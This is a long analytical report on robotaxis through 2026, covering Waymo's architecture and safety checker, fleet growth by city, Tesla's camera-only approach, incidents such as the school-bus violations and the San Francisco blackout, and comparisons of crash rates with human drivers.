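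Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single large network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for safe, full autonomy at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't be refreshed like a web page when that happens. Waymo therefore has a separate system in each car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks them or risks a collision.

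Bojarski and colleagues had taken the opposing view in 2020, arguing that a learned driving network is hard to understand because driving is complicated, and that high performance inevitably sacrifices some explainability. A person can read the rules of a handwritten system, but those rules may fail on a snowy road with no visible lane markings, where NVIDIA's network drove reasonably well. A car can also be unsafe even if each module passes its own test, because many failures happen in the connections between modules.

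A separate checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the driving network proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles, and the checker catches 99 percent of these when the two systems fail independently. A dangerous path then gets through once every 10 million miles. But if half of the dangerous paths come from something neither system detected, such as a dark object on a dark road, one gets through about every 200,000 miles. A checker that is too cautious will also make the car brake for hazards that aren't there. Waymo describes its checker as independent, but hasn't published how often both systems miss the same thing. The checker also uses AI, so it needs to be verified too.

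The case for intermediate outputs is still strong, particularly because developers change their software too often to judge each version by its crashes. If a new version lists the objects it detects, engineers can check those lists against thousands of labeled scenes before testing it on the road. This also works for a learned system, as long as it produces such lists. Axios notes that Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument, since a demanding standard of proof favors the company with the most driverless miles. But its rivals also seem to see a need for some separate protection. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", though the company has published little about how it works.

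### Did end-to-end learning end the delay?

The lack of an end-to-end system was not the decisive obstacle to the first driverless taxis. Waymo's software was still largely modular when its driverless service opened near Phoenix in 2020. ChauffeurNet had not matched conventional planning software in 2018, and as late as October 2024 Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, spoke of "an opportunity to build a Waymo Foundation Model" (Waymo, 2024).

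Machine learning in general has a much stronger claim to have made robotaxis possible than end-to-end learning does. Waymo's modular system already relied on learned models, and it's hard to imagine a city service without them. This supports the 2010s optimists' view that neural networks would be important, but not their predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive.

More plausibly, end-to-end training helped services grow after 2020. A few large models are easier to maintain than dozens of small ones, and they can make better use of the data from a growing fleet. The timing fits, but Waymo was also adding cars, raising money and getting permits in those years, and it hasn't published a comparison that would separate these effects.

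The answer also depends on what "end-to-end" means. Understanding AI quotes Anguelov as saying that the term describes how engineers train a system, which can still have modules. By that definition, Waymo's current cars are end-to-end. They aren't if the term means a single network with no intermediate outputs and no separate check. Thirumalai says Waymo found that such networks couldn't meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. A rival could prove him wrong by running such a system without drivers over a comparable number of miles, with as few serious crashes.

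## Robotaxi services from 2024 to 2026

By late 2026 no American rival had come close to Waymo's driverless mileage. Its cars had covered more than 300 million autonomous miles by October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). Waymo releases its ride numbers irregularly, but often enough to show how the service grew.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Average gain per month since the previous row |
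| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | — |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 17,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 23,000 |
| October 2026 | More than 500,000 | Unknown |

Waymo took three months to double from 50,000 to 100,000 rides, and eleven months to double from 250,000 to 500,000. The number of rides it added each month rose only a little, so growth was closer to linear than exponential. Stumpf's October figure, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, suggests that growth then slowed.

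Waymo aimed to provide one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the company had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf adds that it wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026. At half a million rides a week, each of the 4,000 cars provides about 125, so 8,000 equally busy cars would provide a million. But the fleet had grown by only about 1,000 cars between February and October, and Waymo needed to add another 4,000 in ten weeks, so it will probably miss the target.

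### Where the cars are

Waymo's fleet is concentrated in a few places. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a breakdown of the fleet that Bloomberg published on September 1, 2026.

| Area | Vehicles | Square miles served |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 |
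| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 |
| Miami | Over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | Over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | Over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | Dozens each | 50 to 60 or so each |

These areas add up to about 1,600 square miles, roughly the size of Rhode Island. Las Vegas followed on September 14, with service around the Strip at first (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*). That made 15 cities, five more than Brooks had expected by the end of the year. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five of its existing markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Riders could now go as far south as Torrance in Los Angeles and as far north as La Jolla in San Diego.

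Waymo's service is less evenly spread than its number of cities suggests. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes California Public Utilities Commission figures, which show that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. If the national total was still near half a million a week, California accounted for about 70 percent of it with a little over half the cars. In that case, cars in the newer cities were giving far fewer rides a day than those in San Francisco or Los Angeles.

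Rides reached a record in September, 50 percent above the same month in 2025, but the weekly average was only 8 percent above the peak in April. Rides had fallen to about 288,000 a week in July and August. Hubbard links the dip to Waymo's decision to stop driving on freeways for more than two months. Waymo resumed freeway driving at the end of July and restored access gradually.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 47.9 percent of them without a rider, up from 41.1 percent in the second quarter. The average passenger traveled 4.25 miles, and the cars drove 8.2 miles for each ride. Electric robotaxis always drive some empty miles to reach their next customer or a charger, but that doesn't explain the sudden increase. Hubbard suggests that Waymo added cars faster than customers, sent cars into areas it was about to open, or spread them less efficiently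 while the freeways were closed to them. The first explanation would be the most worrying for a company that plans to multiply its fleet by five, but the data aren't enough to distinguish between the explanations.

The area where Waymo is allowed to operate has also grown faster than its service. In August the commission let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The area in Waymo's filings then grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, in 18 counties. The number of trips in each tract is redacted from the public version of the filings, so outsiders can't tell how much of that area the cars serve.

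Waymo is funding the expansion with money from investors and lenders. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, though that figure also covers the division's other businesses. The division's revenue was $372 million, up only 8 percent from a year earlier.

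### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo follows much the same sequence in each new place:

1. **Mapping.** AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the company preparing to survey the streets of its first German city.
2. **Supervised driving.** The software drives with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo (2025) compares the results with a baseline from its earlier driving, looks for local peculiarities, and adjusts the software if necessary.
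3. **Employee rides.** The specialists leave the cars, and Waymo's own staff become the first passengers.
4. **Public rides.** Waymo lets in people from a waiting list, a few at a time.
5. **A wider area.** It adds neighborhoods and eventually opens the service to anyone with the app.
6. **Freeways.** Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, years after it had started on city streets there.

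Waymo took about a year to open its Denver service to the public. It brought its first cars there in September 2025 and began employee rides on July 8, 2026, when a spokesperson told The Colorado Sun (2026) only that public rides would come "later this year". Public rides began less than eight weeks later, on the same day as in San Diego and Tampa. Tens of thousands of people in each city had signed up, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

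Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo was testing its Hyundai Ioniq 5 with specialists aboard in July 2026. The company had also prepared its newest driving system for snow in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. Denver will be a good test of that work, because Waymo hasn't carried the public through a winter in a city with regular snow.

Waymo wrote in November 2025 that starting to drive without a person in the car had gone from a technical feat to a routine step. The record mostly supports this. Waymo started driverless operation in Miami that month and planned to start in four more cities within weeks, whereas its first expansion, from Phoenix to San Francisco, had taken about two years. But a smooth opening is weak evidence of how a service will perform once it is large, because dozens of cars in 50 square miles will meet fewer rare events than 1,200 cars in 330 square miles.

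### Tesla starts from the other end

Waymo first removed the driver in one suburb and then expanded to other places. Tesla instead tried to remove the driver from a supervised system that it already sold and that works on most roads. Customers across the United States use this system, called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but it remains a Level 2 system.

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars. The driver's seat was empty, but the rides weren't driverless in the sense used here, because an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. A month later Tesla began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area with an employee behind the wheel, because it had no California permit to operate without one. In January 2026 Tesla started giving some rides in Austin with no employee in the car, about three years after Waymo opened driverless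 rides to the public in San Francisco.

Tesla's next step was the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. Curry (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* that Tesla was testing it on Austin's roads by July 2026, while the federal government considered rules that would make such cars easier to deploy. The Cybercab joined the Austin taxi fleet around the start of September, according to Jewiss (2026) in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*.

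By early December, Cybercabs were carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to start using them in Miami on December 10. Tesla also ran a service in Houston. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowdsourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles in Tesla's fleet, most of them in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in many other states.

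Tesla announced the 10 million miles in that headline on December 2 without explaining what the figure included. Kothari notes that it may cover supervised rides and even testing before the service opened. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the company's figure for unsupervised driving at one million miles, around the time the Cybercab entered service. Waymo's cars drive about one million miles every three days in California alone.

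Tesla's robotaxi fleet grew quickly, from a dozen cars to more than a thousand in a year and a half. Tesla builds its own cars, while Waymo buys vehicles from other companies and fits them with its own equipment. But Tesla hasn't shown that a system its customers can use almost anywhere will also work almost anywhere without supervision. Its driverless cars stay within mapped-out zones, as Waymo's do. Tesla's Houston zone covered about 250 square miles in October.

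### Cameras, lidar and maps

Tesla's cars drive using cameras alone. Waymo's latest system uses 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and the detailed maps described earlier.

Musk argues that cameras must be enough if the software is good, because people drive by sight on roads designed for it. Cameras are also cheap, and Tesla has already put them in millions of cars, which record useful examples for training the software. The argument is right in principle, but people also rely on their understanding of what a road is for, and software with less of that understanding may need better measurements than cameras provide.

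The greatest weakness of cameras is in judging distance. In the simplest method, software compares the views from two cameras and measures how far an object shifts between them. If the cameras are a distance b apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an error of e pixels in the shift produces an error in the distance z of about

error = z² × e / (f × b)

When two cameras are used to measure distance, the error grows with the square of the distance. With cameras 30 centimeters apart, a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an error of half a pixel, a car 20 meters away can appear up to 33 centimeters nearer or farther than it is. At 100 meters the error can be more than 8 meters. Lidar times a pulse of light, which takes 667 billionths of a second to travel 100 meters and back. A timing error of a tenth of a billionth of a second shifts the result by 1.5 centimeters at any distance.

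Tesla's neural networks estimate distance more accurately than the formula predicts, because they also use an object's apparent size, its movement between frames and what they have learned about streets. Driving also doesn't require measuring the distance to a truck to the centimeter. Lidar matters more for objects the network has never learned to recognize, such as a mattress on a dark freeway, because they still reflect a laser.

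Each type of sensor has weaknesses. Low sun can blind a camera, heavy rain and dust scatter a lidar's light, and radar penetrates both but gives a blurry picture. Only a camera can detect whether a traffic light is red. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's supervised software after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A second type of sensor is meant to prevent crashes of this kind, although lidar might not have prevented these four.

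Musk has replied that extra sensors make a car less safe, because they may disagree and the software then has to decide which to believe. For measurements of distance, engineers have a standard answer. They weight each reading by its reliability:

combined distance = (d₁/σ₁² + d₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two readings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. If a camera measures a truck's distance as 92 meters with a typical error of 8 meters, and a lidar measures it as 100 meters with a typical error of 0.1 meters, the combined estimate is almost exactly 100 meters. Stanley's software used the same principle in 2005 to combine GPS with motion sensors.

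Musk's objection is stronger when one sensor detects an object and the other detects nothing, since there's no sensible average of a pedestrian and an empty road. Braking whenever only one sensor detects an object would bring back the false alarms that led Uber to delay its cars' braking. But the uncertainty remains without lidar, and the software has no way to detect it.

The argument over maps is similar. Mapping each city costs money, but a car without a map has to work out the lanes and signs each time it passes, which is harder if a tree has grown over the stop sign. Tesla's approach of driving without these maps ought to make expansion cheaper. So far the comparison doesn't favor Tesla, since Waymo was in 15 cities by the fall of 2026, even though it had to map each one first and then take several more steps.

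The cost of lidar has also become a weaker argument against using it. In 2025, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai was selling a lidar for cars at under $200, though a robotaxi needs several, and long-range models cost more. Tesla has shown that cameras alone can support some driverless driving. Showing that they can do so as safely as Waymo's sensors would require crash records from many more unsupervised miles than Tesla has reported.

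### China, Zoox and trucks

The robotaxi service closest in size to Waymo is Baidu's Apollo Go, in China. It provided 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, with a peak of more than 300,000 in one week that December. Waymo passed 400,000 a week about two months later. Wuhan became Apollo Go's best-known market, and the service has also expanded abroad, including to Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

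Pony.ai finished 2025 with 1,159 robotaxis and aimed for more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. It operates in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide had just over 1,000 robotaxis in January 2026. It started a commercial driverless service in Abu Dhabi with Uber in November 2025. Both companies use lidar, and the most widespread driverless services in China and the United States rely on more than cameras.

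Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, built a vehicle from scratch with no driver's seat and with passengers facing each other. The company opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and to people on a waiting list in San Francisco that November. Rides were free at first. US safety standards were written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals, so Zoox needed a further federal exemption before it could charge.

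Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage than robotaxis. In spring 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one in the cab, but it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

### The people who keep the cars running

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, and it declined to tell a senator how often the cars sent them requests for help. California's figures now partly answer this. According to Hubbard, Waymo's staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or once every 206 miles.

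That is much less often than every few miles, the belief Brooks had reported. If the rate was the same in February, when each person on duty covered about 340 miles of driving an hour, each would have dealt with one or two stops an hour. A passenger would have about a 2 percent chance of experiencing one on an average ride. The count may leave out requests that staff answer before the car has to stop, so the total could be much higher. But the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that people secretly do most of the driving.

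The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Empty cars get stuck too, so a company that doubles its empty driving needs more staff to monitor it.

Other companies have used different ratios. Pony.ai aimed to have one assistant for every 30 cars by the end of 2025. Tesla doesn't give a ratio, but Musk told shareholders on December 3 that its staff currently move stuck cars remotely, as Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports. If they steer the car themselves, that is remote driving under the SAE standard, whereas Waymo says that its staff only advise. (Stumpf writes that Waymo needs people to steer its cars out of traffic jams, which doesn't match the company's account.)

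The difference matters for Tesla's plan to sell Cybercabs to the public. Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" in December and more in 2027. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so an owner whose car stops across a junction can't drive it away, and Tesla hasn't finished the software that would let owners move it. Until it does, someone at Tesla has to be available whenever a customer's car gets stuck.

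Much of the other work is routine, such as the vacuuming and charging that depot employees do. Crews go out to cars with flat tires or broken sensors, and in some cities Waymo has paid gig workers to shut doors that passengers left open. A human taxi driver does most of these jobs between fares, and no one counts them as a separate cost.

### School buses

In the fall of 2025, the Austin school district counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to stop when a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. Some of the cars stopped, then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

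NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a bus. Waymo changed its software in November and filed a recall in December that covered more than 3,000 vehicles. (Such a recall is usually a software update and doesn't take the cars off the road.) But the district kept reporting violations, and the NTSB started its own investigation in January 2026.

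In one of the January cases, a remote assistant's error led a car to pass a school bus it had stopped for. According to the NTSB, the car sent the assistant a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

Waymo's cars hit no children in these incidents, but the failures were among the more troubling of the period because the rule about stopping for school buses is simple, the danger is obvious, and the company's first fix didn't work. Unlike a single human driver's mistake, a fault in shared software recurs wherever the same situation comes up until the company corrects it, and the correction then reaches every car.

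### When many cars stop at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars' requests for confirmation overwhelmed staff and led to the blocked junctions that Brooks pointed to.

A staff of assistants that is more than enough on a normal day can suddenly be far too small in a citywide emergency. Suppose 70 assistants are on duty, each answer takes 30 seconds, and 700 cars ask for help within the same minute. The last car waits five minutes. Meanwhile it blocks the cars behind it, some of which will also need help, and any car that gets an answer may reach another traffic light without power a few blocks later.

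Waymo suspended the service and resumed it the next day. It then revised its emergency procedures and gave the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer confirmations. Giving the cars this information was sensible because it reduced the requests for confirmation instead of just adding people to answer them. An earthquake would be harder to handle because it could cut power, damage roads and interrupt the phone network at once.

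Baidu had a worse stoppage in Wuhan on the evening of March 31, 2026. At least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the road, some of them on fast elevated highways, and passengers waited inside while traffic passed on either side. The police attributed the stoppage to a system failure and reported no injuries. Unlike the San Francisco stoppage, which began with a problem outside the cars, this one apparently began in the company's own system, a risk that a fleet of human drivers doesn't have.

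A single car can also do serious harm by stopping in the wrong place. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and move it. Police can drive Waymo's Jaguars this way, but not a Cybercab or a Zoox, because those have no steering wheel. California's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to keep their cars out of areas that officials close off.

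### Gates, floods and a child in Santa Monica

Waymo has also recalled its software over things the cars failed to treat as obstacles. In May 2025 it recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Thin chains are hard for sensors to detect, and Waymo had already addressed the problem in an update. A year later it issued another recall after an empty car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away. The surface of a flood looks flat and clear. Stanley's team had deliberately let their car drive through puddles, which was a reasonable choice for a desert race.

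On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the child stood up and walked to the sidewalk with minor injuries. Based on its model, the company said an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA and the NTSB both investigated.

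If Waymo's numbers are right, the car's quick reaction probably spared the child a much worse injury. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14.

A good driver is careful as well as quick to react, and NHTSA asked whether the car had been careful enough, given the school, the time of day and the parked cars that hid the sidewalk. If the car braked at a constant rate, the distance in which it slowed from 17 mph to 6 would have been enough to stop it completely from just under 16 mph. Slowing by little more than 1 mph before the child appeared might therefore have been enough to avoid hitting the child.

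## How the crash record compares with human drivers

A single crash like the one in Santa Monica can expose a weakness, but even a very safe fleet will have crashes if it drives millions of miles a week. Finding out whether it crashes less often than people do requires a human benchmark, meaning the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than expected from its benchmark for human drivers. The company calculated both crash rates, so it matters how it did this and whether outsiders get a similar answer.

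### Building the benchmark

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of their automated cars, and until June 2025 the requirement covered almost any contact. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. People seldom report such minor collisions to the police. Comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes with those human drivers report would therefore make its cars look far worse than they are.

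Waymo instead counts crashes, regardless of fault, with outcomes that appear in both sets of records: an injury to anyone involved, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that even an outcome that sounds objective, such as towing, can mislead. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, while in 159 the other vehicle was. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage, so a count of towed cars is a poor measure of how bad the crashes were.

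Waymo bases its human benchmark on police crash records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the police figure to account for them. Without this correction, the injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent below it instead of 82 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

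The last step is to weight the benchmark by where the fleet drives:

benchmark = Σ wᵢhᵢ

The human benchmark for a robotaxi fleet should weight the human crash rate in each small area of the city by the share of the fleet's miles driven there. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their citywide rate is 2.8, but the benchmark for a fleet that does half its driving downtown is 4. If the fleet has three injury crashes per million miles, it is safer than people driving on the same streets, even though its rate is higher than the citywide human average.

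The weighting can't account for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than people do.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
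| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95 percent |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82 percent |

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected with human drivers, a reduction of 94.82 percent. These figures imply 58 expected crashes (55 / 0.9482) and three actual ones.

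The difference between 3 and 58 serious crashes is too large for luck to explain. Because three is a small number, it is statistically compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. A bigger worry is that Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of those unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90 percent.

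The results by city show why the benchmark has to be local.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71 percent |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90 percent |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65 percent |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84 percent |
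| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87 percent |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. San Francisco's 90 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the city's very high benchmark, and calculating that benchmark differently would change the figure.

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93, and nine with cyclists, against 65. The reduction in injury crashes was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48 percent (88 against an expected 169). These made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and without them the overall reduction would be 89 percent instead of 82.

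One would expect this of a car that rarely hits the vehicle ahead but can't stop others from hitting it. It could also mean that Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them. The totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but studies of who hit whom help.

The comparison also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, based on Waymo's accounts. In one, an SUV entering a freeway tried to get around a Waymo and collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police records also don't count human-driven vehicles that contribute to a crash without being hit, so the same rule applies to both sides. But if robotaxis cause more such crashes than people do,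 for example by stopping in odd places, these figures won't show it.

### Do outsiders get the same answer?

The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. To account for minor crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes on public roads from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash if it had involved an ordinary car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent, and counted every "maybe" as a "yes".

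That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that difference means little because Waymo had only two crashes there, compared with the 1.9 expected at the human rate.

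The IIHS benchmark for San Francisco wasn't weighted by where Waymo drove, and it covered Oakland and other places that Waymo didn't serve. Human drivers in that area had 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.9 after the usual correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's weighted benchmark is more than three times the corrected figure. Some of that gap must be real, because dense city streets have more crashes than suburbs. But even against the 1.9 figure, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be a reduction of about 64 percent. Waymo therefore has an advantage in San Francisco, but its size is quite uncertain.

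Teoh and colleagues may also have misjudged which crashes to count. Police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes that the team judged too minor to report. If the same share of Waymo's excluded driverless crashes belonged in the count, Waymo's crash rate would be about 44 percent below the human rate instead of 68 percent below. The team thinks its method is already biased against Waymo.

Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 percent less often, but there were only 13 such crashes, so this difference could be due to chance. Waymo's braking may surprise the drivers behind, but not often enough to make these crashes more common than they are for human drivers.

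Waymo's researchers had published similar results in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles and found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. The abstract on Waymo's website gives an 85 percent reduction in injury crashes, but later papers cite the figure as 80 percent. When the team counted every crash with any damage, the results were mixed, and the team advised caution in interpreting them. A follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in intersection crashes.

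Insurance claims offer evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied third-party claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Those rates were 88 and 92 percent below the human rates, which implies that human drivers would have had roughly 75 damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. A third party normally claims against the driver it blames, so these figures reflect fault better than crash counts do.

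*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort the crash reports by type and compared the mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much lower. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two were equally common.

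Comparing the mix of crashes can't show that driverless cars are safer, because a fleet that had every kind of crash twice as often as human drivers would have the same mix. The results still fit the other evidence well. Flattering mileage figures could make Waymo's crash rate look low, but they wouldn't explain why its cars are so rarely the ones that hit someone.

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) found that automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. The data mixed fully automated cars with driver-assistance systems that a person supervises, so the result may not apply to driverless cars, but it is still a reason to publish crash rates by time of day.

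### Objections to the comparison

Waymo wrote or helped write most of these studies, and even the IIHS team had to rely on Waymo's mileage. Overstated mileage could account for an 82 percent reduction only if the cars had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million. Leaving out crashes would be an easier way to distort the results. Cruise, for example, omitted the dragging of a pedestrian from its reports. Waymo does publish a list of the crashes it counts, which researchers can check against the federal files.

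The wording of the reports is a subtler problem, because the companies write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model in Jang's study reached that conclusion from the written account in only seven. Human readers may be less influenced by the wording, but this result is a good reason to prefer measures such as airbag deployments.

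Waymo excludes freeways from both sides of the comparison because it has driven few freeway miles. The comparison is therefore fair, but it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with people at 65 mph, where crashes are less frequent per mile but more violent. This omission matters more now that the company sells freeway rides in several cities.

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026), the transport writer David Zipper argued that we don't know. Nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so we can't calculate their crash rate directly. But they would have to be 5.6 times as safe as the average driver to match Waymo's rate of injury crashes. Even if drunk drivers accounted for 30 percent of serious-injury crashes, as they do of deaths, removing those crashes would still leave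 about 41 expected, compared with Waymo's three. Waymo is very probably safer than ordinary sober drivers too, though perhaps not safer than the best ones.

The average for human drivers is also the right comparison for some purposes. If a robotaxi replaces a typical mile of human driving, the change in injuries depends on how all people drive, including those who drive drunk.

The newer age of Waymo's cars explains very little of the reduction in insurance claims. Recent cars protect people better and often brake automatically, so the Swiss Re study compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were 86 percent for damage claims and 90 percent for injury claims, only two percentage points smaller than in the comparison with all cars.

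**Many of the cars are empty.** An empty robotaxi can't have an injured passenger, and nobody was inside in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that the IIHS team counted. This affects the comparison more than the age of the cars does. Jang found that 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human drivers, and that empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. But empty cars can't explain Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes, which is also 82 percent, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

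Waymo's software keeps changing, and the 271 million miles include every version since 2020, though Waymo drove about 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026.

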